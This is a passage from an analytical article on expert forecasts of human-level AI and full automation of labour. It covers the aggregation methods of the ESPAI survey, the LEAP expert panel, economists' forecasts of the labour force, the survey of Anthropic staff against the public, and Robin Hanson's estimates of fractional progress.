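The published dates also depend on how the analysts combine the answers. They start by turning each person's three points into a full curve. Take someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers in 2023 among people asked for years. A gamma distribution spreads probability over time *t* in proportion to

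*t*^(*k* − 1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*)

where *k* sets the shape and *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis. The computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make the squared differences between the person's three probabilities and the curve's as small as possible in total. For this person, a *k* of 1.5 and a *θ* of about 17 years work well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the three dates.

The curve fits some answers badly because it has only two adjustable numbers and can't pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski found that in these cases the method tends to match two points and ignore the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

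The curve also has to extend beyond 2073, the latest year in the question. Among people given fixed years, the median chances of FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with a *k* of 2 and a *θ* of 94 years comes very close to these figures, and it reaches 50% after about 158 years, in 2181. A person who gave these answers said only that FAOL is unlikely in the next half-century, and the 2181 date comes from extrapolating the curve.

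The next step is to take the ordinary mean of the curves at each year. That mean can reach 50% much later than the date most respondents would give.

Suppose 45% of respondents see almost no chance of FAOL before 2100. The mean probability for any earlier year then depends almost entirely on the other 55%. If they give an average chance of 80% by 2090, the mean for that year is only 44% (0.55 × 0.80). They would have to average 91% for the mean to reach 50% (0.50 ÷ 0.55). The published median could therefore fall after 2100 even if most respondents were fairly confident of seeing FAOL this century.

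The real answers on FAOL look roughly like this. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 from individual curves and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The HLMI answers never split as sharply.

The split also makes the FAOL median unstable. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the FAOL curve took 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, while the HLMI curve took 16 years. If opinion shifted by five percentage points, the FAOL median would move by roughly a decade and the HLMI median by less than three years. This helps explain why the FAOL median has changed so much between survey waves. It also means the 69-year gap overstates how far apart the groups are, since their forecasts for 2050 differ by about 30 percentage points.

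The gap appears in the raw answers too, so the averaging did not create it. Among people asked in 2023 how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues entered the few answers of "never" as 100 million years, whereas in 2022 they had used the longest time that any other respondent gave. They found that the choice of number made no difference to the results, because they average probabilities. Someone who says "never" adds zero to the mean probability for 2100 whether the answer is stored as 10,000 years or 100 million. If they had averaged years instead, these few answers would have dominated the mean. Among people asked for years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, and about three answers of "never" are enough to make it that long.

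### The reanalysis of December 2024

In December 2024, AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through all three of a person's points, and also tried other standard families of curves and another way of measuring the fit. Some of the gamma curves did fit badly, but none of these changes moved the aggregate forecasts much.

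The choice of average matters far more. Adamczewski used the median, which is the middle respondent's probability for each year. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median and flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

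The original method gives 2110 for FAOL in his rerun, against 2116 in the published paper.

The median makes the group look more certain than the mean does. It is lower than the mean for early years, when a minority expecting early dates raises the mean, and higher for later years, when a minority of sceptics lowers the mean. In the example above, if the 55% all gave a 60% chance for some year before 2100, the mean would be 33% but the median would be 60%. If the sceptics grew from 45% to 55% of the group, the mean would fall to 27% and the median to almost nothing. Because opinion on FAOL is so divided, neither average represents a typical view.

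Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it largely for convenience. He also considered averaging odds geometrically, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, while the geometric method gives about 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, but the geometric result falls to about 1%. He couldn't use this method because many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100% in places, and a single certain forecast can force the average to the same extreme.

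He pooled the two milestones because people were quoting only one of them. He checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for at least one milestone. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. He argues that readers will remember a single number anyway, so it should reflect both questions.

Adamczewski is right about the selective quotation, but the pooled date of 2073 is a poor remedy. It doesn't correspond to any question respondents were asked, and it depends on weighting the two sets of answers equally. He points out that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree. But those answers concern one event with one definition, whereas respondents may not have understood HLMI and FAOL as the same event. Pooling also hides the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, which is among the best evidence of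 how unreliable the dates are.

His other proposal, to show how much respondents disagree, is a clear improvement. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

### What can fairly be quoted

A fair short summary gives both dates: in October 2023, AI researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116, though individual answers varied enormously. Quoting either date alone is misleading because it leaves out the other question. The claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" also turns a 50% chance into an expectation and implies a consensus that doesn't exist.

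Adamczewski's advice to quote two points on the curve instead of the median also works without pooling the answers. Across the two questions, the 2023 respondents' combined forecasts gave a 20% to just over 50% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by about 2050, and a 50% to 80% chance by 2110. These ranges are wide, but they don't require choosing one wording over the other.

It helps to compare an individual forecast with both of the survey's medians, 2047 and 2116. Someone who expects full automation to become feasible in 2080 falls between them, and so is not clearly bolder or more cautious than the surveyed researchers. A date of 2030 is earlier than both medians, and a date of 2300 is later than both.

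## Expert panels of 2025 and 2026: AI specialists, superforecasters and economists

ESPAI's latest published answers date from October 2023. The main source of newer ones is LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about monthly since June 2025. Two other surveys from 2026 deal more directly with jobs. In one, economists, AI specialists and others forecast how many Americans would still be in the labour force. In the other, the AI company Anthropic asked its staff and the American public how much of their work AI would be able to do.

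### A panel that answers every month

ESPAI's organisers invite everyone they can reach who has published at certain venues. LEAP's organisers picked individuals, looking for prominent people policymakers would be likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists.

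About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Skill at forecasting geopolitics may not carry over to AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had recently underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts had.

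LEAP's experts are also a more mixed group than ESPAI's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) breaks down the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists (fewer than a quarter), 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The mix probably matters little, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups' forecasts, and these were rarely statistically significant.

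The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, nearly three times as long as the median ESPAI respondent. Panellists also explain their answers in writing, and the experts' explanations average 92 words per answer. On many questions panellists give low, middle and high figures, so readers can see how sure each person is.

The main advantage of a standing panel is that its organisers can question the same people again. When ESPAI's forecast dates shifted between 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues had to check whether a change in respondents was the cause. LEAP's organisers can compare each person's new answer with their old one. In the summer of 2025 they asked panellists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. They repeated the question nine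 months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

A drawback of a standing panel is that people who spend most of an hour every month thinking about AI's future gradually become less typical of their professions. Those who stay may also be the ones who find the subject most important.

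### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP's forecast of artificial general intelligence comes from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The milestone is commercially available AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The standard is how well people performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise if workers improve with AI's help.

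The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives the experts' overall forecast:

| By | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
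|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the overall median in 2057 or 2058.

The true date could differ for two reasons. First, the conditional curve is probably not straight. It takes 11 years to climb from 25% to 50% and 15 years to climb from 50% to 75%, and a curve that slows down like this reaches the halfway mark a little before a straight line does. Second, the two medians may come from different people. If the panellists most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest, the same person gives the median answer to both questions and the multiplication is exact. If some panellists are sure of AGI but expect it late, while others doubt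 it but think it will come soon if at all, the median of everyone's overall forecasts could be earlier or later.

A median in the late 2050s is about ten years later than the 2047 date that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The later date is surprising because LEAP's milestone excludes physical work and allows a much higher cost, and the panel answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. Part of the explanation may be that LEAP's system has to be on sale, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. HLMI respondents were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, an assumption absent from LEAP's question as published. Government restrictions could also delay LEAP's milestone, since even a highly capable system would not meet the definition if it were kept off the market. In the panel's next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting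 Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

That wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Another wave, on AI's possible benefits, ran from 16 June to 7 July, and the institute reported it in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Neither report gives a new date for AGI, so the spring figures remain the panel's forecast.

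### Forecasting the panel's verdict

The AGI question asks what the panel will agree on, not what will exist. An earlier LEAP question with a similar design led to a dispute in November 2025. It concerned three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, use much the same scenarios and summarise them along these lines:

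| Progress by 2030 | Research | Freelance software jobs | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Almost all jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people |
| Rapid | Research that takes years finished in months or days | Better than every freelancer | Help in any home or factory |

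LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the experts had been asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for the progress made. The blogger titotal, following up an objection by Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out that a forecast of how a group will vote differs from the probability that an event will happen.

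The gap between a panellist's own probability and the share of the panel they should forecast can be large. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Their expected share is about 36% (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20), which is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule because the rule penalises squared errors. Someone with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would personally give rapid progress only a 4% chance (0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × 20 ≈ 23).

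Few respondents probably did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and titotal reports that one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others forecast the vote, and nobody can now tell which answers are which. The 23% figure is a fair summary of respondents' beliefs if most gave their own probability, but it is probably too high if most answered the question as written.

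The institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a forecast of "rapid progress" cannot be scored objectively, whereas the panel's votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, added that the method separates forecasters' own stubbornness from their expectations, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what other panellists will say.

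titotal accepted that some questions should be scorable but wanted the panel to answer the plain question as well. That is the better design, because a reader who learns only that someone expects half the panel to vote "rapid" can't tell whether the person is unsure about AI or unsure about the panel. The dispute affects one question out of 18 in the first three waves, though it is one of the few about AI progress in general.

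Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so a panellist who expects less than that has no option to choose. The rewording does not address this. Offering "slow" as the lowest option may also lead people to predict more progress than they would have unprompted.

These problems affect the AGI question less, because panellists estimated the chance that a majority would agree, not the size of the vote, and the definition is much more precise than three long scenarios. Even so, their dates are for when the panel would agree that AGI had been reached. Testing a system against top professionals in every office occupation would take a huge effort, and experts who disagree about AI now may take years to concede that the standard has been met. The experts may therefore expect AGI itself somewhat before the dates they gave.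 LEAP is a three-year project, so a vote in 2050 or 2065 is hypothetical. The institute headed the result with the claim that most experts expect AGI before 2100, which again presents a forecast of the panel's vote as a forecast of AGI itself.

### What economists expect to happen to jobs

Karger and colleagues asked how many people will still have jobs after AGI, which a forecast of its arrival date does not show. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists had published on AI, spoken at major conferences about it or taught at leading departments. The AI specialists worked for AI companies or studied AI policy.

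Each respondent gave probabilities for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, then made one forecast of the US economy that took everything into account and one for each scenario. Respondents were to treat the scenarios as descriptions of what AI could do, not how widely it was used. An ability counted only if AI could match the cost and reliability of people today.

The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet in every group, the median respondent expected only a small fall in the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), about what demographic change would produce without AI. Economists explained their caution by citing the slow spread of earlier technologies, possible infrastructure shortages and the likely response of governments. The median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, somewhat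 above official projections but far from a break with past growth.

The forecasts for the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, are more surprising. The economists expect labour force participation in the United States to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts attribute roughly half of that decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Participation was last that low before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

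Labour force participation includes people who are looking for work, so a country could have 55% participation and mass unemployment. But the economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 in this scenario, and neither figure suggests that they imagine an economy running largely without people. The median expert in the summer wave of LEAP's panel gave a somewhat higher forecast of 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades.

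One reading is that economists have thought harder than AI researchers about what happens after a machine can do a job. When machines take over some tasks, the remaining human tasks often become more valuable, and standard economic models, which describe machines that do only some of the work, predict no lasting loss of employment from new technology. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, as in HLMI, few human tasks would remain to become more valuable. The rapid scenario falls just short of this, and economists could read its wording as leaving large areas of work that still need people.

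LEAP's early waves also suggest slow adoption. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The public's median was 10%. Assistance is a far weaker condition than replacement, since a person still does the job.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked staff at the AI company Anthropic and American adults largely the same questions in August 2026. Over half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers.

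According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language account of the survey on a software developers' forum, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults, and 1,334 staff from all of Anthropic's departments took part in an internal poll. On average, employed Americans thought AI would be able to do the work of 28% of their working hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff put the figure at 75%. The staff were answering about their own jobs, and many of them are programmers and researchers, so their average is a poor guide to nursing or building work.

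The staff's answers contrast with those of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, who expected AI research to become automatable later than driving, retail sales or surgery. Both can be right, because a job that is 80% automatable still needs a person for the rest. But the staff expect a large change in their own work soon, and they use the newest systems every day. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the American adults said that a task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less with AI.

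Anthropic's staff are hardly neutral, since they chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress and many stand to gain if it comes. The public poll's respondents had signed up for an online panel, so adults who don't use the internet are missing. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% answered "don't know", and the analysts excluded them. The staff survey had no "don't know" option, although staff could skip questions. None of this is likely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 5% and more than half.

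In August, 39% of American adults thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. When Morning Consult asked a new sample of 7,613 adults in September, 44% thought so. Many Americans expect AI to be able to do outstanding science within four years, but very few expect it to be able to do most of their own job. Perhaps they think their work depends on physical presence or on dealing with people, or they may know their own job's complications better than they know a scientist's.

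Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model that Anthropic had built. The median growth rate it produced for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. The respondents did not forecast these rates themselves. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for a growth rate, the median was 2.5%. The samples and dates differ, but the size of the gap suggests that AI's abilities affect the economy much faster in the model than people expect.

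### Disagreement about machines and disagreement about jobs

The two surveys of 2026 seem to give opposite explanations of why people disagree. Sacher and colleagues found that the staff and the public differ greatly over what AI will be able to do. But in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. This suggests that the two groups have similar ideas about how automation affects jobs and differ mainly over how much automation is coming. Karger and colleagues, by contrast, found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they have different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they differ over how fast AI will improve.

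Karger and colleagues divided the differences between forecasts into those that came from disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is and those that came from disagreement about how it would affect the economy. The larger part came from disagreement about the economic effects. An invented example illustrates the distinction. Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and expects participation in 2050 to be 55% if it happens and 60% otherwise. Her overall forecast is 59% (0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 60). A colleague who thinks rapid progress is twice as likely, but agrees about its effects, arrives at 58%. Another colleague agrees that the chance is 20% but expects participation of only 35% after rapid progress, and arrives at 55%. The disagreement about the economy changes the forecast by four percentage points, compared with one point for the disagreement about AI.

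The findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Sacher and colleagues compared the averages of two groups chosen for their very different experience of AI. Karger and colleagues looked at the spread among individual experts and found that differences between their groups were small compared with those within each group. Two groups can show the same average link between automation and unemployment even if the members of each disagree widely about it.

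Karger and colleagues' result may also overstate how much of the disagreement is about economics. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, while many of the forecasts are for 2050. Two economists may both assume rapid progress by 2030, but one may expect it to stall after that while the other expects robots and software to do almost everything by 2050. Their employment forecasts would differ because of their beliefs about technology, but the calculation would count the difference as one about economic effects.

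In LEAP, too, a person's profession is a poor guide to their forecast. Its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists give similar answers on average, but individuals within each group differ widely. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between individuals and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. The heads of leading AI companies stand out more clearly, predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

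The size of the economists' discount matters more than the exact split in comparing forecasts of machine labour. An economist could agree with an AI researcher that machines will surpass people at most tasks by 2030 and still expect most adults to be in the labour force in 2050. If "taking over human work" means that people no longer hold the jobs, most of these economists expect it to happen long after machines are capable of it, if at all.

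## Robin Hanson's two to four centuries and the 2017 panel on brainlike computers

In *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked ten technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had earlier spent about nine years in AI research. He expected such computers within about a century if people manage to build brain emulations, which are detailed computer models of particular scanned brains. Without emulations, he expected them to take two to four centuries.

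Hanson wrote that computers as capable as brains would cost less and would therefore take over almost all job tasks. Humans would have to retire, though he thought they would own most of the capital and grow rich. Unlike most of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed, he expects people to lose their jobs soon after machines become capable of doing them, so his forecast is long because he expects technical progress to be slow.

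| Panellist | Date | Reason given for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | By 2029 | None |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | "Soon" | The falling price of computing |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Perhaps a few decades, with great uncertainty | Hardware will soon match the brain, but algorithms are hard to predict |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | 20 to 50 years | Techniques of 2017 too weak for language and common sense |
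| Martine Rothblatt, founder of a transhumanist movement | This century | None |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Well over 100 years, maybe many hundred | None |
| Robin Hanson, economist | About a century with emulations, two to four centuries without | None |

Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, gave no date. He thought it might take machines a long time to match traits such as empathy and ingenuity, along with the brain's small size and low energy use.

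Schmidhuber based his forecast on the price of computing, which he said had fallen about tenfold every five years since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer some 75 years earlier. At that rate, the same money would buy a million billion times as much computing as it did then. He expected cheap devices with the raw power of one brain soon, and with the power of all human brains a few decades later. However, a price trend can help predict only when the hardware will be available. Bostrom himself distinguished hardware from algorithms, and his "small number of decades" was a guess about the algorithms. Marcus's doubts about the techniques of 2017 are a reason to rule out an early date, but they don't explain why 50 years should be enough.

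Brooks answered his own question instead, about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". He thought machines might match dogs in this respect in 50 to 100 years. Neither ESPAI milestone requires consciousness, and an employer doesn't need it from a machine that drives a truck or audits accounts, so his answer is a poor guide to when he expected machines to be able to do all human work.

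The 2016 ESPAI survey, the wave closest in time to the panel, had median years of 2061 for HLMI and about 2136 for FAOL. Marcus's range of 2037 to 2067 includes the HLMI median, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 is 32 years before it. Hanson's range without emulations is 2217 to 2417, so even its start is about 80 years after the FAOL median. These comparisons are loose because the panellists attached no probabilities to their dates. Kurzweil's date, for example, could be a median or a year by which he felt nearly certain.

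### How Hanson arrived at centuries

Hanson gave the magazine no reasons, but he had published a calculation in a 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*. He wrote it 21 years after presenting a paper at the main international AI conference. He guessed that in the last twenty years AI had covered 5–10% of the distance that separated it from human ability at the start of that period, at least in the areas he knew best, which dealt with probability. He had noticed no acceleration. He put the same question to a few other people with twenty years in the field, at a conference on uncertainty in AI, and they roughly agreed.

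The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at that conference was a system that generated sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated 2,247 video-sentence pairs and found the sentence true in 27% of them and relevant to the main event in 8%. Hanson thought this was a good result for such a hard problem.

To turn a percentage into a date, he assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years, then

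years for the whole journey = 20 ÷ *f*

and the years still to go are that figure minus the 20 already spent.

| Distance covered in 20 years | Whole journey | Still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 years | 80 years |
| 10% | 200 years | 180 years |
| 5% | 400 years | 380 years |
| 1% | 2,000 years | 1,980 years |

Hanson told the magazine two to four centuries, which is how long the whole distance would take at 10% or 5% every 20 years. In the 2012 post he was less specific, concluding that AI probably had at least a century to go and perhaps a great many centuries.

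Over the next five years Hanson asked the same question of specialists he met at conferences, workshops and private events, and added their answers to the post. He asked them to judge their field as people understood it twenty years earlier. Someone who picks fields in hindsight tends to pick the ones that advanced quickly, and so overstates how fast AI as a whole has progressed.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which the group kept updating, collects the replies. The table below gives most of them, along with the total time to reach human-level ability that each implies.

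| Subfield, year of reply | Distance covered in 20 years | Whole journey | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations people can understand, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 4,000 years | Not given |
| Robotic grasping, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 2,000 years | Faster |
| Computer-assisted training, 2013 | About 1% or less | 2,000 years or more | Not given |
| Analogical reasoning, 2012 | 5% | 400 years | None |
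| Early human vision, 2014 | 5% | 400 years | Slower |
| Big data analysis, 2015 | 5% | 400 years | Faster |
| Robotics, 2016 | 5% | 400 years | Faster |
| Knowledge representation, 2012 | 10% | 200 years | None |
| Constraint reasoning, 2015 | 10% | 200 years | Slower |
| Language, 2016 | 10% | 200 years | Faster |
| Language, 2013 | 20% | 100 years | Not given |
| Constraint satisfaction, 2013 and 2016 | Already past human level | – | – |

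Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, as in drawing up a timetable. Two specialists told Hanson that machines had reached human level at it twenty years earlier.

### Weaknesses of the calculation

A specialist's answer is partly a forecast, because anyone who says "5%" is also estimating the other 95%, which nobody has travelled yet. This weakens part of the method's appeal, which is that specialists only describe the history of their own field and the forecast comes from arithmetic, so their lack of practice at forecasting seems not to matter.

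The sample is also small and haphazard, consisting of about fifteen people Hanson happened to meet. One of them studies vision in humans, and another gave a figure that wasn't for any particular subfield. Nothing suggests that he picked people for their views, but their fields don't represent AI as a whole, let alone all human work.

The experts Hanson asked didn't measure progress on a common scale. In 2013 Claire Cardie told him that research on language had come 20% of the way to human level in twenty years. In 2016 Henry Kautz said 10%, although he had seen the field speed up in the previous five years. At a constant pace, the full distance would take 100 years by Cardie's estimate and 200 by Kautz's. Specialists in constraint satisfaction said their field had passed human level, while Francesca Rossi, who works on the closely related problem of constraint reasoning, said hers had come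 10% of the way and that progress was slowing.

Two people can disagree like this even when they accept the same measurements. Suppose a program that transcribes speech gets 64 words in every hundred wrong, and twenty years later it gets 32 wrong, while a human gets 4 wrong. Someone who counts errors would say the program has eliminated 32 of the 60 it needs to, or 53%, and at that rate will match the human in about 18 more years. Someone who counts halvings would say it has completed one of the four it needs (64, 32, 16, 8, 4), or 25%, and has 60 years to go. Both ways of counting are valid, and Hanson didn't tell people which to use.

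Such differences have a larger effect when the percentages are small, because *f* is the divisor, so the method is least precise when it gives the latest dates. If a specialist is unsure whether to answer 50% or 55%, the estimated total time is 40 or 36 years. If the choice is between 5% and 10%, it is 400 or 200 years.

The assumption of constant speed matters even more. A field that has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would need another 380 years at constant speed, but only about 68 if its speed doubles every 20 years. According to AI Impacts' later count, three of Hanson's specialists reported a steady pace, four reported acceleration, two reported a slowdown and six gave no answer. These differences may partly reflect when the specialists replied. All three who saw a steady pace answered in 2012, and all four who saw acceleration answered between 2014 and 2016. Three of those four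 placed the start of the speed-up between 2011 and 2013. Hanson made his estimate in 2012, when the speed-up had barely begun.

Another difficulty is deciding which subfield should set the date. Hanson's two to four centuries describe a subfield in the middle of the range. In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about brain emulation, he took them as the time for half of the subfields to reach human level, and argued that a broadly capable machine would probably take longer because it needs most of them. A milestone that covers every task can't be reached until the slowest subfield gets there. On these figures, robotic grasping alone would delay it for some two thousand years, since many jobs involve picking things up.

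That conclusion is hard to believe. The calculation probably goes wrong by treating each subfield as if it had to reach human-level ability on its own, when a method that works in one field can spread to others. Kautz and the roboticist Jeff Legault worked on different problems, and in 2016 both said that progress had picked up in the previous five years. A single advance that spread across AI would produce this pattern, but two replies are too few to show that this happened.

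### Hanson's case for the outside view

Hanson defends his method as an "outside view", a forecast based on the record of similar cases. An inside view starts from the details of the case, such as what the newest system can do and seems to lack. He distrusts inside views of AI partly because one misled him. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about striking new demonstrations, concluded that machines would soon out-think people and left for Silicon Valley to work on them.

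In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson tells this story and says that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that each time many people decided human-level AI was close. He thinks they go wrong because our minds feel simple to us but are far more complex than we can see by looking inward, so we are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain".

This argument supports caution about excitement over a new product, but it also undermines his survey, in which he asked people to judge those same distances. If specialists tend to underestimate what remains, Hanson can claim that the true dates are later still, but not that the estimates of 5% and 10% are reliable enough to put the date between two and four centuries away.

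Hanson also bases his view on how he thinks innovation works. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he doubted that AI progress would be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning. Progress is lumpy when a few large breakthroughs account for most of it. If progress comes from many small improvements, no single one can change the overall speed by much, and the average of the past twenty years is a sensible guide to the next twenty.

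An outside view still depends on which past period the forecaster chooses. Hanson's first respondents described roughly 1992 to 2012. People who look back over a later period can use the same method and get a much earlier date.

### The same question put to AI authors

ESPAI asked its respondents nearly the same question. Each person named the area of AI they had worked in longest and gave the number of years. They then considered three levels of progress in that area: where it stood when they started, where it stood at the time of the survey, and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied there. They estimated what fraction of the distance from the first level to the third the area had covered so far.

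The calculation is the same as Hanson's, except that it uses the respondent's own years in the area instead of 20. If a respondent has worked in an area for 10 years and thinks it has come 35% of the way, the whole distance would take 10 ÷ 0.35, or about 28.6 years, at that rate. That leaves about 19 years.

The median result in the 2023 survey was also 19 years, which points to 2042. Grace and colleagues compare it with the waits respondents gave when asked directly, which were 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Even 19 years may be too long by the respondents' own account, because the calculation ignores acceleration. In 2023, 60% said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half.

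The most detailed comparison with Hanson's results uses the 2016 ESPAI wave. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) calculated the median wait from 2020 in both surveys. It was 372 years for Hanson's specialists and 36 years for the 107 usable ESPAI answers. The 372-year figure is what a 2012 reply of 5% progress in 20 years gives, since that rate implies 400 years in total, minus the 20 already spent and the 8 between 2012 and 2020.

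When AI Impacts showed Hanson the gap, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Dividing the ESPAI answers by experience supported him:

| Who answered | Median years to human level | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's specialists, 2012 to 2017 | 372 from 2020 | 2392 |
| ESPAI 2016, at least 20 years in the area | 142 from 2020 | 2162 |
| ESPAI 2016, at least 10 years | 86 from 2020 | 2106 |
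| ESPAI 2016, everyone | 36 from 2020 | 2056 |
| ESPAI 2016, under 10 years | 24 from 2020 | 2044 |
| ESPAI 2023, everyone | 19 from 2023 | 2042 |

Only eight people in the 2016 group had twenty years' experience, so the figure of 142 is very rough. But the direction is consistent, and splitting the group at ten years gives larger samples, with 38 people at or above that level and 69 below it.

AI Impacts offers two explanations. Most of the progress may have happened recently, in which case a veteran's average includes slow years that a newcomer mostly missed. Or newcomers may overestimate the importance of the progress they have seen.

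The first explanation can produce an enormous gap without any disagreement about the facts. Imagine a field that in 1992 was 100 steps from human level. It covered 10 steps by 2012 and another 30 by 2023. Three people who accept this history would give the following answers:

| Year asked | Looking back to | Distance covered | Years left at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1992 | 10 of 100 steps in 20 years | 180 |
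| 2023 | 1992 | 40 of 100 steps in 31 years | About 47 |
| 2023 | 2012 | 30 of 90 steps in 11 years | 22 |

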